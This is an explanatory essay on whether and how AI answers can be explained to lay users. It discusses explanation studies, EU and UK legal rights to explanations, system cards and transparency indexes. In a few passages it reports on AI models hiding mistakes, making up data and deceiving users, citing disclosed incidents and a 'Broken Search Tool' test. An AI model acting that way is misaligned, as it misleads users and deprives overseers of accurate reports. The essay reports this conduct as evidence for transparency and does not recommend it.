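*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states its main finding in its title. For the study's longer reasoning texts, the researchers had a model condense the original trace into three reasons for the final decision, written in the first person as if it were working things out in the moment. The study is therefore better evidence about polished reasoning than about raw traces, but polished reasoning is closer to what most users see.

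### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations do not always increase overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, reports that explanations increased overreliance in some studies and reduced it in others, and notes that the effect depends on how much people know about the subject.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) accounts for the difference well by treating checking an AI's answer as something people do when it is worth the effort. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when good performance paid more.

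Suppose the tenant's deposit is $1,200 and she thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the chatbot is wrong. If checking would reveal a mistake and save the deposit, it is worth up to $200 of her time and trouble. A persuasive explanation that lowers her estimate to one in sixty makes the same check worth only $20. She may then reasonably decide not to check, although the answer is no more likely to be right than before. An explanation that identifies which clause of her lease to read gives her more reason to check, because checking then takes less time and trouble.

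This also accounts for many of the disappointing results. Participants in the exam study could not verify the answers, so an explanation could hardly make verification easier. Fok and Weld, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. An explanation can help with this even if it does not describe how the model reached the answer. Haiku's account of carrying the 1, for example, is easy to check even though the model did not add that way.

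Checking a language model's answers matters because they are often fluent and convincing even when wrong, as Kim and colleagues note. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, observe that people also invent plausible reasons for their own behaviour after the fact. Listeners cope by probing those reasons and checking whether they stay consistent over time. Chater and Myers recommend doing the same with AI, for example by asking what its answer would be if one assumption changed. They warn that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable.

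### Simplification and distortion

An explanation for a lay reader can be faithful, at least when it explains why the model gave one reply rather than a specific alternative. It will leave out almost everything that happened in the model, but that is not a fault in itself. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that even scientific explanations are always incomplete.

A simplified explanation leaves things out but is still true, whereas a distorted one reports something that did not happen. Suppose the company runs the tenant's message 100 times as she wrote it and 100 times without the mention of scuff marks, and the model answers "yes" 70 times with the mention and 15 times without it. The company could then tell her, "If you hadn't mentioned the scuff marks, the answer would usually have been 'no'." This explanation leaves out how the scuff marks had their effect,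 but it is easy to understand, it is true of the model, and it answers her question.

Now suppose the model still answers "yes" 70 times in 100 after the scuff marks are removed. The explanation "The answer was yes because scuff marks count as damage" then distorts how the model reached its answer, even if it is legally correct. The same words under the heading "Legal grounds" would not be a distortion, because they would make no claim about the model. Chatbots seldom make clear whether they are explaining the model's answer or giving legal grounds for it.

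An omission can mislead as badly as a false statement. In the earlier program with 1,000 features, the three largest contributions all favoured "yes" but the answer was "no", so an explanation that listed only those three would mislead. An omission is misleading if restoring the missing part would change the answer to the reader's question. In the earlier example of two circuits, the scuff marks and the word "keep" are each enough for a "yes". It is true that the scuff marks pushed the model towards "yes", but a tenant told only this will wrongly conclude that the answer would have been "no" without them.

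One more sentence would correct this: "The answer would probably have been 'yes' anyway, because of how you worded the question." It is short, faithful and easy to understand. It would also make her trust the answer less, as she should, because her choice of verb doesn't affect who is entitled to the deposit.

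## What the law entitles people to have explained

Whether the tenant is entitled to such an explanation depends mostly on who used the model and for what purpose. EU and British law impose several duties to explain, but most cover decisions that organisations make about people. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has far fewer rights to an explanation.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

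Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can see the data that an organisation holds about them. If it has made an automated decision, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities advise organisations to find simple ways to explain the rationale or the criteria, but say they don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. This left it unclear how much organisations must explain, and a dispute over a phone contract eventually took that question to the EU's highest court.

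### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. But the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested very good credit. It explained that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. When the City of Vienna declined to enforce that decision, CK went to court again.

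An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose the data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. For a simple scoring formula, these disclosures would come close to a full explanation.

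In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because she could not be expected to understand either. A file of model weights would be inadequate for the same reason.

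The Court of Justice framed the question as whether people can demand an "exhaustive explanation", but it did not use the word "exhaustive" in its answer.

It also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a lender can't refuse on the grounds that nobody understands its neural network. For credit profiles, the court suggested explaining how far different data about the person would have changed the result. A lender can work this out without understanding the network, by changing an entry and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

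Sometimes this kind of explanation is not much help. In the earlier program with 1,000 features, removing any one of the tiny contributions behind the "no" would not have changed the answer. Changing it to "yes" would have required removing 398 of them. The explanation "No single fact would have made the difference" would be short and true, but it would give her very little to contest.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much she can see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the ruling prevents its use in these cases.

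### The AI Act after the July amendments

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others are listed in Annex III, including systems for recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum applications. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording before and after.

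Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used a listed high-risk system to make a decision about them, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. But the organisation has to explain only the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could probably do this without describing how its model works internally. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

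Annex IV lists what the maker of a high-risk system must document for regulators and assessors, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises, the test results, and its accuracy for the groups of people on whom it will be used. The maker must also describe any technical measures that help the organisations using the system to interpret its outputs. Annex IV gives affected people no right to receive this documentation.

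Some of these duties apply already, but others will not start for a year or more.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR explanation of automated decisions | Now |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| Annex IV documentation for systems on the Annex III list | From 2 December 2027 |
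| Annex IV documentation for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

The July amendments postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in a postponed section. So probably no one can rely on the right before December 2027, although the Act doesn't expressly settle the point.

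If a model of high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Lawmakers postponed these duties because preparations were running late, not because explanations had proved impossible. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

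### What reaches an ordinary chatbot

Article 50 does apply to chatbots, and the law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that its duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-generated. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

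A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies are treated more leniently. Under the article, the tenant would learn that she was talking to a machine, which she presumably knew already, but the company would not have to explain any answer.

The model behind her chatbot may also be subject to Article 53, which requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties entitles her to know why the chatbot answered "yes". They began in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

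Her position would change if somebody used AI to decide what happened to her deposit.

| What happens in the EU | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86, once it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| She asks a chatbot for advice | Almost certainly not, as nobody has made a decision about her | No |
| A letting agent considers an AI recommendation, then decides | No, if the agent really makes the decision | No, because the list does not include deposit deductions |
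| The agent's software keeps the deposit automatically | Probably | No, for the same reason |
| A dispute-resolution service uses an AI tool built to apply the law to cases like hers | Only if no human really makes the decision | Probably |

In the first case, she could still ask the chatbot company for a copy of the personal data in her messages. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, which leaves some room to argue that it should cover other cases too. But the ruling in CK's case does not establish this.

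### Britain's draft guidance

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision still counts as solely automated only if it has no meaningful human involvement, so the tenant's chatbot answer would almost certainly fall outside the rules in Britain too.

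For decisions that do fall within them, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance in March 2026. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), says organisations must explain how they reached the decision about the particular person, and that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. They can then ask for a human review, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

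Another chapter, *What rights do people have?* (2026), advises against overly technical explanations of algorithms or code because they are likely to make decisions harder to understand. The ICO and the Court of Justice therefore agree that giving the most complete explanation is often a mistake.

Organisations using a large generative model would find it difficult to do some of what the draft recommends. The ICO wants systems to leave an audit trail of their key decision points, and organisations to understand why a system did not choose any alternatives it considered. Suppose a letting agent's model gives "keep the deposit" a probability of 0.7 and "return it" a probability of 0.2. The agent can easily record both numbers, but researchers have not solved the problem of explaining why the second is so much lower. The draft says that organisations "should" do these things, whereas they "must"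 understand either the rules that apply to the decision or the factors that influenced it.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also prepare a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases.

### Do regulators demand the impossible?

Rao argues that regulators have to give something up. These laws consistently give up completeness, so the argument is not the serious problem for them that it would be for a law requiring full explanations. CK is entitled to a concise account of how a company used her data to reach one result, and Article 86 covers the main elements of one decision. Rao's theorem guarantees only that a simple explanation fails somewhere, and that failure may have nothing to do with CK's case.

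Annex IV contains the wording closest to an impossible demand, a requirement to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" meant a model's weights, a 60-character note on each of ten billion weights would fill 200 million pages. The word more likely refers to factors such as income or age, since the same passage requires only the system's "general logic", and Annex IV applies only "as applicable" to each system. Annex IV does not mention circuits, but a company that chose to submit one as evidence would have to address the disagreements between analysts that Mahale measured.

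The laws are much stricter about faithfulness. The words "actually applied" in the ruling on CK's case rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. Facebook's old advert explanations named at most one of an advertiser's criteria. They would probably also fail the legal test if they concerned a decision covered by the GDPR, because people must be able to understand which of their data a company used.

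This creates a risk for any organisation that lets a language model make decisions and then uses the same model to write the letters explaining them. Such a letter would probably be concise and easy to understand, but the organisation would not know whether it was faithful unless it also tested the model. The person who received the letter would find it even harder to tell. The Court of Justice set no standard for testing whether an explanation is faithful, and left courts and regulators to examine any evidence that a company wants to keep secret. CK had an unusually good reason to be suspicious, because she had been refused a €10 contract despite a very good credit score.

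## What transparency can offer users

The tenant has almost no legal right to an explanation of her chatbot's "yes", but the company could still give her useful information about the system. In a 2023 discussion in Real World Data Science, Louisa Nolan of Public Health Wales argued that people need to know what a language model can and can't do, what text it draws on, what that text leaves out, and what they should check. She didn't think they needed to understand the mathematics behind it.

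### Published tests and known failures

Large developers usually release a new model with a system card that describes how they tested the model, what risks they found and what safeguards they added. The tenant would mainly want to know how often the model is wrong about tenancy law. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on health, but none of its first ten sections is about legal advice. The section on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, starts on page 19 and is less than two pages long. The section on monitorability, or how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, is about 27 pages long.

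An overall accuracy figure wouldn't help her much either. If a model answered 95% of a large test correctly and tenancy questions made up 1% of the test, it might have got all the tenancy questions right or all of them wrong.

Outsiders often can't check the figures that developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Almost all the results (96.5%) lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature setting. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

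Reports of failures can be more useful than scores because they show users what kinds of mistake to look for. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI described six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it would report future incidents. But *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that developers update only a few cards with failures that happen after release. Most cards also focus on the model and omit the software around it, though a fault in a chatbot's search tool could mislead the tenant as badly as a fault in the model.

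Some evidence suggests that people prefer shorter documents. In a study of 235 people, 105 of them members of the public, *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a brief card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. Developers gave the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. These ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions.

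The experiment with New York flats is more relevant, because a short note about an unusual flat, shown beside it, improved people's estimates. A warning about tenancy law would probably help a tenant more beside the model's answer than on page 19 of a system card.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies that build large general-purpose models one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition.

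| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36.

The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

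Other signs of a decline don't depend on the scoring. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, earning 27% of the available points on average. They earned 46% for information about the model itself and 49% for its distribution and use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, adds that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information such as the model's size and architecture.

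Consumers seem to get less transparency than businesses do. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing resources as the rest. A bank can make disclosure a condition of its contract, but a consumer with a free account can't. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

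A high transparency score doesn't necessarily mean a company is helpful to lay users. A company earns one point for disclosing how much water training consumed and one point for disclosing how much the training data overlaps with the tests. The overlap, which no company disclosed adequately, matters far more to someone deciding whether to believe a test score, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

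### Could the tenant use a system card?

In 2012, the Royal Society called for "intelligent openness" in science, and in a 2019 briefing it argued that the four criteria for such openness are also relevant to explainable AI. Information should be accessible, so that people can find it easily; assessable, so that they can judge how reliable it is; intelligible to its audience; and usable by others.

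Current system cards are easy to access. Anyone can read OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) online, as a PDF or as separate web pages with a linked list of contents. But the tenant would first have to know that system cards exist and which model wrote her answer.

Readers can assess the cards to some extent. Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication. One correction fixed figures that were labeled with the wrong model. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so readers don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's own tests. But developers often leave out details about how they ran their tests. Reuel and colleagues compared results that both a developer and an outside group had reported, and found that the developers had supplied none of the basic details needed to repeat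 the test, while the outside groups had supplied 16.6%.

The cards are much harder for lay readers to understand. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm "as low rather than very low". Most people could follow that, but a few lines later they would have to make sense of "ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, and ExploitGym". The GPT-6 Astra card has headings such as "Metagaming in Training" and "CoT Controllability".

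Length is another obstacle. The Fable 5 card has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by someone who reads these cards regularly and still skipped parts of this one. At two minutes a page, the whole card would take more than ten hours to read.

A security team could use such a card when deciding whether to give an AI system access to its network. The tenant could do very little with it, because she could read it carefully and still not learn how often the model is wrong about deposits.

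She might do better with a specialist's summary. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post from four days after the GPT-6.2 card's release, focuses on what was new and important in the card. But even summaries can assume some background. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on another card, suggests that confused readers ask a chatbot. This is practical advice, but those readers would then depend on a chatbot to explain how reliable chatbots are.

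Reuel and colleagues have built a website that presents test results differently to researchers and to other readers. The 12 people they interviewed for it were technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, so the site may suit regulators better than lay readers such as tenants.

### Where the training data came from

OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-5.2 in a single sentence of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The data includes public information from the internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The tenant would want to know whether it includes the current tenancy law where she lives, but she can't learn that from the sentence. She also can't check the sentence, because she can't see the data.

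Even a complete list of documents would not show which of them led to her "yes". It would mostly help her indirectly. A housing charity might use it to find that most of the advice about deposits came from another country, or from landlords' websites, and could then warn tenants. Similarly, the Royal Society notes that image-recognition systems may work badly for minority groups because of the data they were trained on.

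### Sources for an answer

The evidence that links to sources help users is stronger than the evidence for other forms of transparency. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, sources alone made people more accurate whether the chatbot was right or wrong, whereas explanations alone helped only when it was right.

This benefit depends on whether the sources support the claims, which can be measured in two ways. Suppose a reply makes five claims about deposits and cites a source for four of them, but only three of the sources support what the reply says. A company could truthfully advertise that 75% of the citations support their claims, even though only 60% of the claims have support.

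In the New South Wales test of tenancy advice, some accurate answers cited sources that did not support the claim. The tenant can't tell from that test how often her own chatbot does this, because the rate is likely to vary with the model, the subject and the search tool.

She can check her own answer without knowing the average by opening the link, finding the passage, and seeing whether it supports the chatbot's claim and applies to her kind of tenancy. The source may have had nothing to do with why the model answered "yes", since a chatbot can produce an answer first and search for supporting sources afterwards. That doesn't matter if she only wants to know whether the answer is legally correct.

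### How sure the model is

A chatbot can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for every level $p$ that it states,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

so 80% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence are right.

A confidence figure can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose two chatbots each answer 600 tenancy questions and get 500 right. The first states a confidence of 83% every time. The second states 95% for 400 answers, of which 380 are right, and 60% for the other 200, of which 120 are right. Both are well calibrated, but only the second helps a tenant decide whether to check the answer she gets.

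Stated confidence is also different from the probability of 0.7 that the model gave to "Yes" as its first word. The 0.7 is how likely the model is to begin its reply with "Yes", and some of the remaining 0.3 may belong to other ways of agreeing, such as "Generally".

A single answer can't show whether a chatbot is well calibrated. Testing this requires comparing its stated confidence with how often it is correct across many questions, preferably about tenancy, because a model that is well calibrated on geography may not be on law.

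Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to its reliability than its explanations. In the Real World Data Science discussion, Giles Pavey of Unilever suggested instructing a model to quote its source and to say when it isn't sure. This takes little effort and is worth trying, but the model's "I'm not sure" is also generated text, so someone needs to test whether it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

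### Asking again

The tenant can test the chatbot herself by changing her question and comparing the answers, even if the company discloses nothing. Chater and Myers argue in their Warwick Business School article that this kind of probing should continue throughout a system's use and not end with the developer's safety tests before release.

A user could often learn something by asking the same question three times. If the model begins with "Yes" 70% of the time, "No" 20% of the time and something else 10% of the time, there is about a 65% chance that the three replies won't all begin the same way. If they differed, she would know that the question is less settled than the first reply suggested.

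Small experiments can mislead, though. In the earlier example, the model answered "yes" 70 times in 100 with the scuff marks mentioned and 15 times in 100 without them. Although that effect is large, if she tried each version once, she would have only a 60% chance of getting a "yes" with the scuff marks and a different answer without them. A company could run each version 100 times and show her the result.

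Answers can also be consistent but wrong. Someone who keeps rewording a question may stop at the first answer they like, which is worse than asking once.

### What an agent did

Some chatbots now act as agents that can search the web, open files and send messages. If an agent uses the tenant's lease to draft a letter to her landlord, a record of its actions could show that it opened last year's lease instead of the current one, or that its search for the deposit rules found nothing. She could check either point in a minute.

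The software should create this record, because the model's own summary of its work may be wrong. In September, OpenAI disclosed incidents that included models hiding mistakes. Its GPT-6 Astra card has a test called "Broken Search Tool" in a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

A record of which model answered is of little use to users who never see it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how, when safeguards flagged a prompt, Anthropic's apps had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Professional evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested, and an ordinary user would probably never have noticed the switch.

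A record of actions can show that the agent opened the lease, but it doesn't explain the answer because it can't show how much the lease influenced the "yes".

### Someone who can correct the answer

If the chatbot is wrong, the tenant needs someone who can correct the mistake. The Royal Society's briefing points out that a person's ability to contest a decision depends on appeal processes and the structure of the organisation, as well as on explanations.

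Reporting a bad answer to the company differs from appealing against it. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes a section on performance in cases flagged by users, which suggests that complaints can help OpenAI test its models. This may help later users, but no one has to give the tenant a better answer.

A housing adviser is a better source of legal advice. The adviser can correct mistakes about the law without knowing anything about the model, and a tribunal can make a binding ruling. When an organisation has used AI to make a decision about her, she needs someone there with the time and authority to change it. That reviewer may also find the model's explanation persuasive, so it makes sense for them to look at her evidence before the explanation.

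Together, these forms of transparency answer some of her original questions much better than others.

| Her question | What helps | What she still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Which words in my message mattered? | Changing them and asking again, several times | How they had their effect |
| What computation produced the "yes"? | None of these | Nearly everything |
| What would have changed the answer? | Asking again, for the model; sources or an adviser, for the law | Whether some untried change would also have worked |
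| Is the answer legally correct? | Sources and an adviser; test results and stated confidence give only the odds | Sometimes the outcome, until a tribunal decides |

Test results, training data and records of an agent's actions hardly appear in the table, because they are mostly useful for answering questions she didn't ask, such as whether she should have used this chatbot at all.

### What disclosure costs

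People can exploit what they learn about a system. The Royal Society gives the example of tax authorities that check returns for features associated with evasion. If those features became widely known, evaders would avoid them. Similarly, a letting agent who knew exactly which phrases led a dispute-resolution tool to favour landlords could put them in every claim.

Disclosure can also expose private information. An agent's record might contain the tenant's lease, bank details and messages, and training data may include text from people who never expected anyone to read it again. The Royal Society warns that some forms of transparency could reveal sensitive facts about individuals or put vulnerable groups at risk.

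The most obvious problem with a 319-page card is information overload. Companies can reduce it by giving different readers different documents. An auditor could see the full logs and test data under a duty of confidentiality, while the tenant would see the sources for her answer and a warning about the most likely mistakes in answers like it. This would also limit gaming and protect privacy, but the tenant would have to trust the auditor.

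### Can good results replace reasons?

Some people think that users don't need explanations if a system performs well and someone is accountable for its mistakes. In the 2023 discussion, Martin Goodson of Evolution AI pointed out that nobody understands how humans think either, and that we can ask a language model for its reasons just as we ask a person. Chater and Myers make a similar comparison. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections that neither its owner nor anyone else can inspect, yet patients still accept treatment from doctors.

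Citizens' juries held in 2018 suggest that the public accepts this argument in some settings but not others. Britain's data protection regulator and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries, in partnership with the Alan Turing Institute. Jurors weighed explanation against accuracy for AI systems that diagnose strokes, match kidney donors with recipients, shortlist job applicants and select offenders for rehabilitation programmes. They put accuracy first in health care but valued explanations highly in criminal justice. Explanations mattered more to them when someone might need to challenge a decision or change their behaviour. The juries met four years before ChatGPT was released, so they did not consider a system that answers almost any question.

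Others argue that people are owed reasons, however good the average result. An offender who is refused a place on a programme and told only that the system is right 95% of the time cannot show that they are among the other 5%. A model can also answer every test question correctly and still fail in rare cases.

The comparison with doctors has other weaknesses. Chater and Myers accept that we trust people partly because they think roughly as we do, so their stated reasons are a better guide than a model's. Doctors also change more slowly than models. Trevor Duguid Farrant, a statistician in the 2023 discussion, noted that an expert might not finish reviewing one version of a model before the next came out. One doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a popular chatbot can affect everyone who asks the same question.

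In reply to the comparison, the Royal Society argues that important human decisions don't rest on trust alone. Doctors ask for second opinions, courts hear appeals, and auditors examine public services. If we accept opaque human decisions because of these safeguards, an opaque AI system needs similar ones before it deserves the same trust.

The Society concluded from the juries that a black box may sometimes be acceptable if someone can verify that it is more accurate than the available explainable method. This is a sensible test for advice. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit is much like a patient, in that a correct answer helps her more than an explanation of how the model found it. But companies can't expect her to accept good performance instead of an explanation when outsiders can't check that performance, and most published test results still come from a single party.

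If a letting agent keeps her deposit because of its software's output, her situation is more like that of the offender who wants to challenge a decision. She would need to know which facts counted against her, even if independent tests had shown that the software was usually right.
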